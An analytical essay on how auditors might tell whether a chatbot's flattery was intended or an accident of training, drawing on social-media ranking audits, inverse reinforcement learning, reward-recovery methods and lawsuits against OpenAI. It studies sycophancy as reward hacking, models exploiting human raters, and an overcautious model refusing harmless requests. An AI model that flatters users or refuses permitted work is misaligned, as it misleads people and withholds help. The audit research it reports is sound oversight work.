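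Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Compared with a chronological set of recent tweets, the ones it selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set. User preferences therefore don't explain the algorithm's selection of political tweets, at least if preferences are what people say they want on reflection.

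Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. They also had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement.

What Twitter users click on can differ from what they prefer on reflection, much as a chatbot's reward can differ from its users' interests. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what Twitter wanted, just as it depends on what the developer wanted when a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up ratings. In Twitter's internal tests, engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. If that was Twitter's aim, the algorithm was working as intended and this was not reward hacking.

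### The weights that audits did not find

None of these studies revealed the relative weights a platform's ranking formula gave to different kinds of response. Facebook shows how much these weights can matter. In 2017 it began counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes when ranking posts, but told the news site Mashable that reactions counted just "a little more than likes". The public learned the real figure four years later, when *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported on internal documents. A month later, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in *The Washington Post* described how staff had argued over the weight. It drew on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

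Outsiders had noticed the effects much earlier. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would promote interaction between friends and family. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread, and blamed the new ranking. Peretti had a commercial interest in saying so, but Facebook's data scientists shared his worry. Hagey and Horwitz describe memos in which the data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

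Peretti could make a roughly correct diagnosis because Facebook had announced the change and he had his own figures on how different posts performed. He could not have known that Facebook's internal scoring gave a significant comment 30 points and a like only one, or that the company was partly motivated by alarm about falling numbers of comments and shares. Internal memos described that alarm, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had publicly presented the change as good for users' well-being.

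A simplified calculation shows why an audit would have struggled to find the weight of five. Suppose Facebook scores a post by adding the predicted chance of a like to w times the predicted chance of an emoji reaction. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reaction, and post B has 5% and 3%. B ranks above A if 0.05 + 0.03w is greater than 0.10 + 0.01w, so w must be more than 2.5. An auditor who knew the predictions could narrow down w by comparing many pairs of posts, but Facebook kept both its predictions and its weights secret. If the software had given B an 8% chance of a reaction, B would have come first even with a weight of one, so an auditor who saw only the order of the posts could not have told whether a large weight or a high prediction had put B first.

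The documents also help show what Facebook intended. The blog Techdirt fairly objected, in *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, that the Post's headline singled out anger when all five reactions carried the same weight. The equal weights suggest that Facebook wanted strong reactions in general and boosted anger by accident.

But a staff member had warned early on that the weighting might favour controversial posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook considered reducing the weight of angry reactions that year but decided against it. It set the weight to zero in September 2020, after which users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. An outsider looking at angry posts could not have established that Facebook had knowingly kept the boost to anger for at least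 a year.

When Twitter released its code in March 2023, it made public the weights its ranking algorithm gave to replies, likes and retweets. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like half as much as one retweet, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. But the release did not include the trained models that predict who will reply to what, or the data behind them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains. Twitter, by then renamed X, published newer code in early 2026, but researchers told Engadget that this did not give them the transparency they needed either. EU law now gives vetted researchers a way to get some internal platform data.

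### The same designs applied to chatbots

A chatbot auditor can change one component at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, as Ali and colleagues did with advertisements. Most of the components an auditor can change belong to the deployment layer.

Memory is the easiest cause to remove. A chatbot may flatter someone because it has stored signs that this person enjoys praise. To test this, an auditor could adapt the YouTube design by taking two new accounts through identical conversations in which the user welcomes compliments. The auditor would then switch memory off in one account and ask the same new questions in both. If the chatbot flatters both users equally often, memory is probably not responsible. A simpler check is to look at the first reply to a new account, where flattery cannot be a response to earlier conversations.

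Some chatbots also let users choose a personality, such as friendly or blunt. If an odd phrase turns up equally often under every setting, the wording of any one setting is unlikely to be the source. A phrase that appears under only one setting is harder to interpret, because the instruction behind that setting may cause it directly, or the company may have trained the model to respond to that instruction in a particular way. If the blunt setting removes flattery, this shows that an instruction can suppress flattery but not where the flattery came from.

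Comparing the consumer app with the developer interface, or API, tests more of the deployment layer at once. Suppose a chatbot endorses users' mistaken claims in 60% of replies in the app and 35% through the API. Something about the app probably accounts for the extra 25 percentage points, perhaps the system prompt, routing to another model, or a different version under the same name.

If the company has published its system prompt, the auditor can add it to the API requests. If the rate then rises from 35% to 60%, the prompt is enough to produce the gap. If it rises only to 40%, most of the gap is still unexplained. The original 35% most likely comes from training, unless the company also adds hidden instructions to API requests.

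Sampling before and after an update comes closest to testing training itself. Suppose the rate in the app jumps from 35% to 60% in the week a new model arrives, while an older version still available through the API stays at 35%. The steady rate in the older version shows that the auditor's questions and scoring haven't drifted. If both models were built from the same pretrained base, the pretraining text is also unlikely to explain the jump. The cause could then be a change to the examples, the reward, the system prompt or all of them together. Peretti had a public announcement to work from, which the auditor may lack. The auditor also needs to start sampling before the update, because the company may withdraw the old model. Researchers who wanted to test YouTube's system from before 2019 faced the same problem.

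Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same message can get praise once and criticism another time. This makes all these comparisons less precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 95 replies from each version. To detect a difference between 60% and 55%, the auditor needs about 1,500 from each. Those replies should come from many different questions, since 1,500 answers to one question are evidence about that question only. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated their comparisons because even identical YouTube bots received different recommendations.

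Silent updates remain a problem however many replies an auditor collects. If an auditor tests the app on Monday and the API on Friday, a change that the company made on Wednesday will look like a difference between the two. Companies may also give different users different versions at the same time. Imana and colleagues ran their paired advertisements simultaneously. A chatbot auditor can similarly alternate between app and API, assign accounts to each condition at random, and repeat a fixed set of questions every day to catch unannounced changes. But a before-and-after comparison cannot be simultaneous. If the company rewrites its system prompt without announcing it in the same week that it releases a new model, the auditor may attribute the prompt's effects to training.

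An auditor can also adapt the Twitter study to examine the reward indirectly. Recruited raters, like those in the conflict test for flattery, could choose between a flattering reply and a frank one, then choose again after seeing a fact-check. If they prefer the flattering reply at first but the frank one after the fact-check, a company that trained on quick ratings could have accidentally made its chatbot flattering, though the votes cannot show that the flattery was accidental.

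## The case that outputs cannot reveal the training objective

Audits of employers and platforms can often show what a system responds to, but they rarely show what the people behind it wanted. Better audit design may not fix this. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, have shown that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, even if they know exactly what the agent would do in every situation. An auditor who had a chatbot's reply to every possible message would face the same problem.

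### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. More realistic rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot always chooses a flattering reply over a frank one. A reward of ten points for flattery and nine for frankness would explain this, as would ten and zero. If the flattering reply was also always the longer one, a reward for length would explain it too. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that most clearly favours the observed behaviour over its alternatives. The researcher supplies this rule, so it narrows the choice without adding evidence about which reward was used.

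*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data, by looking for the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. One such change, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each action. Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, Φ assigns each situation a number, and γ is the present value of a point earned one step later.

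Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a point on the next turn is worth 0.9 points now. A developer could add a bonus of 0.9 points whenever a reply leaves the user pleased and take away one point on the next turn. The two cancel, so the best way to behave stays the same, provided the last turn of a conversation carries no bonus. Nobody could tell from a perfectly trained chatbot's behaviour whether its reward had included this bonus.

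Any of the matching rewards is enough to train another chatbot to behave the same way in the same setting, but an auditor who wants to explain a chatbot's flattery needs more than that. Skalse and colleagues also proved that an inferred reward can be almost unconstrained in a new setting where actions have different consequences.

Inconsistent choices can reveal more about a reward than consistent ones. Suppose someone picks the better of two options more often the larger its advantage, according to a known formula. The frequency of each choice then shows how far apart the rewards are, whereas consistent choices show only which is higher. A chatbot that flatters in 40% of its replies may therefore reveal more about its reward than one that always flatters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for agents with this kind of randomness,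 observing them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about what that reward is. But these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Without that knowledge the problem is much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. It proves that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help.

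Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but their scheme also fits a chatbot's developer well. The company's aim corresponds to the reward, its training process corresponds to the planner, and the chatbot's behaviour is the result. All four companies below would release a chatbot that flatters people.

| What the company wanted | How its training worked |
|---|---|
| A flattering chatbot | As planned |
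| Frank advice | Raters enjoyed praise, and training followed the raters |
| Nothing in particular on this point | The chatbot copied a habit from its example answers |
| A chatbot that never flatters | Training produced the exact opposite of what the company wanted |

The last row is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so an agent that wants frankness and gets everything backwards is about as simple as one that wants flattery and succeeds. An agent that wants nothing and just behaves as it does is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person's aims and biases would need a much longer program.

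People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable mistake, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. For example, people don't usually assume that someone who failed an exam wanted to fail.

An auditor can make similar assumptions about companies. An auditor can safely assume that a company doesn't train its chatbot to do the reverse of what it wants, which rules out the last row. But no equally safe assumption separates the first row from the second, because companies want people to enjoy their products and also want to give good advice, and raters who like praise are an ordinary source of error. An auditor can therefore rule out the theorem's strangest cases, but still can't tell whether the behaviour comes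 from a deliberate design or a common accident.

A model of how people behave can supply the missing assumption. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI short stories in which someone has to comment on, say, another person's cake. Each story gave the speaker's real opinion in stars, and the language model chose among eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". They then fitted to these choices a model of polite human speech, which assumes that a speaker balances being informative, being kind and being seen to care about both.

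The fitted weights moved in the expected direction when the researchers told the models to be informative or to be kind, so they seem to measure something. But they are weak evidence of what a developer rewarded in training. In eight models that Murthy and colleagues trained, the starting model appeared to influence the weights more than the feedback data or training method did, so a chatbot that puts kindness first may have done so before its developer rewarded anything.

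### What inside access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a practical case that auditors need more than a model's outputs. It distinguishes two kinds of deeper access. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company made and deployed the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

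Critics of black-box audits also make arguments that don't depend on the mathematics of rewards. Auditors can find a fault by sending messages to the chatbot, but they can't show that a fault is absent, because there are far too many possible messages to test. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. Asking the chatbot to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

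One of their examples is sycophancy, where an auditor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. Black-box tests can offer reassurance only by collecting conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the model's activations could train a classifier to detect from them whether the user had sounded conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers in this way. The test is less useful when a classifier succeeds, because the activations can encode a user's politics without that information affecting the answers.

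In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used this kind of access to test language models on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. To test the effect of gender, for instance, they removed any explicit mention of it from the text, shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with gender, and checked whether the decision changed. They found that the decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where ordinary paired tests showed little or no dependence.

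Shifting activations directly could put a model into a state that no real application would produce. Cyberey and colleagues addressed this by changing the text differently from the original paired test, and the new test also revealed bias. That supports the white-box result, but it also means a better black-box test could have caught some of what the original missed.

White-box access still gives auditors only the finished model, and its weights don't record what anyone intended. Outside-the-box access is more valuable for questions of intention. Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a risk to "intentional choices", and that internal evaluation reports show how a developer responded to what it found. A page of instructions to raters may therefore be more useful for this purpose than a model's weights, although the weights would be the most dangerous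 material to leak.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum because they work on any model, carry less risk than stronger access, and produce results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This faithfulness is an advantage over experiments on activations. Casper and colleagues don't deny that queries are useful, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

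### Comparing a chatbot with its reference model

Researchers know a good deal about how companies train chatbots, which weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimistic mathematical argument, because it assumed that the planner was unknown. If an auditor also has the reference model from before the training stage in question, the change in behaviour can reveal a lot about the reward.

In a common form of preference training, the developer looks for the model that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write π for the probability that the tuned model gives to a response and π_ref for the probability that the reference model gave it. The penalty is the average of β ln(π/π_ref), where β is a number that the developer sets. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. (Shapira and colleagues used β for how hard the developer optimises,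 so theirs is the reciprocal of this one.)

When training has found the best model, r − β ln(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a given message, where r is the response's reward. If it were higher for one response than for another, the developer could improve the total by shifting some probability towards the first. Rearranging gives

π = π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses A and B to the same message, Z cancels:

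r(A) − r(B) = β · [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

The auditor can estimate everything inside the square brackets by sampling replies from the two models.

Suppose 5% of the reference model's replies open with flattery, and 40% of the tuned model's do. The log ratio is ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, for flattering openings and ln(0.60/0.95), or −0.46, for plain ones. If the reward was constant within each type, it was therefore about 2.54β higher for flattering openings. A thousand replies from each model would be enough to estimate the 2.54 to within about 0.3. Without knowing β, the auditor could not convert the gap into reward points, but could compare it with the gap for another habit.

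An outsider could not learn any of this from the tuned model alone. If the reference model had also flattered in 40% of its replies, the reward would have been the same for flattering and plain openings. If the reference model had flattered in 70%, the reward would have been about 1.25β higher for plain openings, and the company would have been training its chatbot to flatter less. An outsider who saw only the 40% might accuse that company of encouraging flattery.

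The assumption that reward is constant within each type also matters, especially for odd phrases. Suppose a tenth of the reference model's flattering openings were "What a great question", and only that phrase earned extra reward. A reward advantage of 4.77β would produce the same overall rise in flattering openings from 5% to 40%, but the phrase would rise from 0.5% of replies to 37%, while other compliments would fall from 4.5% to 2.8%. An auditor who counted phrases separately in both models could tell a reward for one stock phrase from a reward for flattery in general.

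### Recovering a reward from replies

Counting works when the auditor already knows what to count. Researchers have trained separate models to estimate the reward in order to account for any other differences between two replies.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by fitting a scoring model to rate non-toxic text from the tuned models above toxic text from the originals. In the best runs, the scoring model sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller language model and 89% for the larger one.

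The experiment also showed how the ambiguity arises. The researchers saved 60 versions of the recovered reward for the smaller model. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible readings of the reward, but it is a drawback for an auditor trying to find out what a company did. The researchers had also specified which difference to look for by pairing toxic with non-toxic text.

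*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate with a range. The method starts with a wide spread of possible rewards and updates it with each batch of paired responses, so the remaining spread shows how much ambiguity is left. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that concentrates on the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Reporting the spread is more honest than reporting one answer, but a narrow spread can still be wrong. If the company's training didn't work as the method assumes, more data may only make the auditor more confident in a mistaken reward.

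The most developed version is contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *IR³*. For each prompt, they take one response from the tuned model and four from the reference model, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's response. The network scores each response, and the probability it assigns to a response being the tuned model's is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all five.

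Suppose one of the five responses opens with flattery and the other four don't. With the rates above, a flattering opening is evidence for the tuned model by a factor of e^2.54, or 12.7. The best possible guess therefore gives the flattering response a probability of 12.7/(12.7 + 4), or 76%. To guess this well, the network must learn the log ratios between the two models, which by the formula are the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Nobody needs to calculate Z, which would involve every possible response. Because the constant varies by prompt, the recovered reward can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt.

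Beigi and colleagues tested this on five known reward models, each of which they had used to train a version of Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In 84% to 88% of response pairs, both rewards scored the same response higher. They also used the recovered rewards to train new models from the same starting point. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' outputs to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

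For one of the reward models, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, and barely improved with more. An outside auditor could collect that many responses. The results are good evidence that outputs can reveal most of a reward when the auditor has both models and the training was simple. They are consistent with the earlier theorems because Beigi and colleagues knew the planner and needed only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

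To find out what the recovered reward responds to, Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the scoring network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one response. Each feature raises or lowers the score by an amount that the researchers can read off. They then took known examples of reward hacking and looked for features that raised the score on them by over two standard deviations more than usual.

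For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Across the three kinds of hacking they studied, a score built from the flagged features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. In a model that was too cautious, training against the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, so these features were more than incidental signs of the problem.

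### What a recovered reward leaves open

For most commercial chatbots, an outside auditor can't do any of this, because companies rarely release the reference model. Using a model from an earlier stage instead can badly distort the answer. Suppose the base model flattered in 5% of replies, fine-tuning on example answers raised this to 20%, and preference training raised it to 40%. An auditor who had only the base model would calculate a reward gap of 2.54β, when the correct figure for preference training is 0.98β. The auditor would blame raters for a habit that came mostly from the examples. Yang and colleagues argue that pretraining and fine-tuning establish most of the flattery in the open models they studied, so this mistake is a realistic risk.

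The formula also yields a reward whether or not the company used one. For any two models that can produce the same responses, β times the log ratio is a reward that would turn one into the other. If the company had fine-tuned its chatbot on flattering examples, or used a system prompt telling it to flatter people, an auditor using the method would still find a reward for flattery. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that preference training alone accounts for the difference between the two models.

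Even then, the developer's training has to resemble the formula. Developers may stop training before reaching the best model, combine several rewards or change the reward partway through. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of that link will be entirely free of error.

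These results concern how wrong an inference can be. Beigi and colleagues measured the actual error in five cases and found that the recovered rewards were close to the true ones, even though their training runs probably didn't match the formula exactly either. But each run used a single reward and a known starting point, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on the longer and messier training of a commercial chatbot.

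The search for hacking features relies on about 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled as hacked, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for hacking that nobody has anticipated. The method can find what distinguishes the labelled examples, but the labels depend on a judgement about what the developer wanted, which the method can't test. A company might prefer long answers with plenty of caveats, perhaps on legal advice, and then the same 22 features would be part of the design.

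Even a perfectly recovered reward shows what training reinforced, but not what the developer wanted. One company may ask its raters to favour encouragement while another company's raters simply like praise, and both can end up with the same reward. An auditor would have to read the instructions to the raters to tell the two cases apart.

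## The case for judging effects, and when intention still matters

Most outside auditors will never see a company's instructions to its raters, but people who think effects matter more than causes believe auditors can do useful work without those instructions. Someone who puts savings into a bad business plan because a chatbot praised it loses the same amount whether the company wanted an agreeable chatbot or its raters just liked agreement. Intention is also hard to prove because the company controls most of the records that might reveal it.

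Users are poorly placed to protect themselves from manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot, and scripted five kinds of manipulation into the conversations. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them, the highest rate for any of the five. Every group saw the manipulation, so the study cannot show how many people would have taken the same advice from a frank chatbot. But a simple warning at the moment of manipulation cut compliance across all five kinds from 71.7% to 53.7%. The software could issue these warnings without explaining the manipulation it detected.

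Rules that depend on intention or knowledge can also reward a company for not investigating. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to find out whether its new chatbot harms people by flattering them. There is an even chance that it does, and fixing it would cost $20 million. The company owes $100 million in damages only if it knowingly releases a harmful chatbot. Testing the chatbot, and fixing it if necessary, costs $11 million on average, while not testing costs nothing. If the company owed the damages whether or not it knew, not testing would cost $50 million on average, so testing would be cheaper.

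US courts partly address this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. But in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court limited wilful blindness to people who believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that never thought to test for flattery would not count as wilfully blind.

### Laws that judge effects

US employment law covers both intentions and effects. In a disparate-treatment case, the employee must show that the employer treated people differently because of race or another protected trait. In a disparate-impact case, the employee challenges a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group, and the employer's motive doesn't matter.

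The leading disparate-impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs when 34% of white men in the state had one and 12% of Black men did. White employees without diplomas who had got those jobs before the rule were doing them well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

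Under the current statute, employees must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it does, the employees can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, but that the employer refuses to adopt. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute.

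A regulator could borrow these steps from employment discrimination law and apply them to flattery. In the earlier example, a chatbot endorses users' mistaken claims in 60% of replies in the app and 35% through the developer interface. An auditor would show that the higher rate harms people, and the company would have to say what users gain from it. If the 35% version proved just as useful, the company would need a good reason not to switch. Nobody would have to prove why the app flatters people. The company's knowledge would matter only at the last step, because it can't refuse an alternative it doesn't know about.

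The EU's Digital Services Act takes a more preventive approach. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its operator has extra duties to assess the service's systemic risks, reduce them and submit to independent audits. These risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health. They can come from a service's design, its functioning or the way people use it, so a company cannot escape these duties by showing that a harm was accidental.

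*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT should carry these duties because it combines features of a search engine and a platform. Its search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. An operator with these duties has to look for harm, so it gains much less from not knowing about it. Its assessments also leave dated records of what it found, so a law that judges effects can produce evidence of what the operator knew. Fault still matters for penalties, since the Commission can fine a company only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

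US product liability law has two categories of defect that resemble the accident and the design. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a fault in the intended design itself. Plaintiffs often prove one by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

A flattering model behaves the same way for everyone who uses it, whereas a manufacturing defect usually affects only a few units. Plaintiffs can therefore treat unwanted flattery as a flaw in the design of the whole model, whatever the company wanted. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) does this in a complaint for a ChatGPT user, Allan Brooks, which names the GPT-4o model itself as the defective product.

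### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that harmful products were safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and California followed in November, alleging deception and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

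Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Arizona's five counts as a useful guide to the theories involved. Three relate to flattery, and the other two concern unlicensed professional advice and hacking by AI agents. Arkansas adds claims of negligence and defective design, and Montana relies on a privacy law with special rules for minors. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among Florida's claims. The details vary between states, so the last two columns of the table are only a general guide.

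| Claim | Example | What the state has to show | Does it depend on knowledge or purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety | All eight October suits | The statements misled consumers | Often not |
| Hiding "dark patterns" such as sycophancy | Arizona | OpenAI left out an important fact and meant consumers to rely on the omission | Yes |
| Unfair design | Arizona | The design caused serious harm that users could not easily avoid | No |
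| A design feature that prolongs minors' use | Montana | OpenAI used such a feature without the required consent | Unclear |
| Negligence | Arkansas, Florida | A reasonable company would have foreseen and prevented the harm | Only on what OpenAI should have known |
| Defective design | Arkansas, Florida | The design was unreasonably dangerous | Usually not |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Florida | OpenAI knew that its statements were false | Yes |

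Arizona's claim about hidden dark patterns deals with flattery most directly, but it is one of the hardest to prove. If the flattery was an accident that OpenAI had not noticed, OpenAI was not hiding it. The claim of unfair design could still succeed on those facts, because it depends on the harm.

Montana's claim is harder to classify. Its law restricts the use of a "system design feature to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service. A court could read "to" as referring to the company's purpose, or ask only whether the feature has that effect. It would also have to decide whether a chatbot behaviour that emerged from training is a design feature.

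The October complaints also use flattery as evidence of intention. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable. The inference from flattery to intention is weak if it rests on the models' replies alone.

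An earlier letter from 40 attorneys general suggests a different cause. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the letter defines sycophantic outputs as those of a model that seeks human approval, including by "tailoring responses to exploit human evaluators", which is close to a definition of reward hacking. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed the behaviour that raters had rewarded and kept it because it held users' attention, but the states would need evidence of that.

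In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. The company also says teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average. This is some evidence that ChatGPT does not hook most of its young users, but the average could be that low even if a small group used it for hours.

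No court has settled these questions. A memo on hiring outside lawyers for the Iowa Attorney General describes the claims as novel and says they "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

### Why the cause still matters

People who care about causes can accept that a harmful chatbot needs fixing whatever the company intended. But they argue that the right remedy, the degree of blame and the chance of recurrence all depend on the cause.

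EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the orders Florida wants from its court, including orders to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict the company's collection of children's data. OpenAI could comply with an order about advertising by changing its advertisements, even if ChatGPT still flattered users. An order to change the training would have to identify what to change. New instructions to raters would do little if the flattery came from fine-tuning examples, and new examples might not help if the reward still favoured agreement.

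A defender of the effects view would say the court should set a maximum rate of flattery and let the company work out how to meet it. This is a good answer for behaviour that is easy to measure, because the company has the records and the court doesn't, but it is less convincing when the question is whether the behaviour will recur.

Suppose a company passes the court's test by adding a sentence to its system prompt that cuts the rate of flattery from 60% to 30%. If the raters' preferences caused the flattery, the next model will probably have the same tendency, and businesses that use the current model without the prompt will still get the 60% rate.

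If the company wanted flattery because it keeps people talking, it may obey the court's order and find another way to hold users' attention, such as ending every reply with a tempting question. A regulator who knows the cause has a better idea of what to test next.

Blame affects the size of the penalty even when liability doesn't require intention. Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. State law reserves these for wilful violations, where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Carolino (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that the attorneys general of those four states also call OpenAI's conduct "willful, reckless, and unlawful".

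The effects view is therefore most useful for deciding when to act. Evidence of serious harm is enough reason to make a company change its chatbot, and waiting for proof of intention would leave people exposed to that harm. But the view helps much less with choosing a lasting repair or a fair penalty.

### Records that could prove intention

Five kinds of dated record are especially relevant to intention, and they provide different evidence. One is the grading rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score replies during training.

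| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | What the company told the public it wanted | It may be an aspiration or publicity |
| System prompt | What the company told the chatbot to do in the product | It reveals little about training |
| Instructions to raters | What the company asked people to favour | Raters may not follow them |
| Grading rubric | What earned points in training | It may reward things its authors did not foresee |
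| Launch decision | What staff knew and accepted at release | It may record the decision without the reasons |

Instructions to raters are often the best of these for judging intention, because the company wrote them to get work done and did not expect the public to read them. Suppose 30% of companies that want flattery tell raters to prefer replies that make users feel good about their work, and 2% of companies that want frank advice do so. If auditors find that instruction, the evidence favours intention by 15 to 1. If they don't find it, the evidence favours an accident by only 1.4 to 1 (0.98 to 0.70), because most companies that want flattery wouldn't write it down so plainly.

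System prompts can be just as explicit, but they need careful reading. The instruction to match the user's "vibe", which a Reddit user cited to explain GPT-4o's flattery, would show that OpenAI wanted the chatbot to adapt its tone, but not that OpenAI wanted it to endorse false claims.

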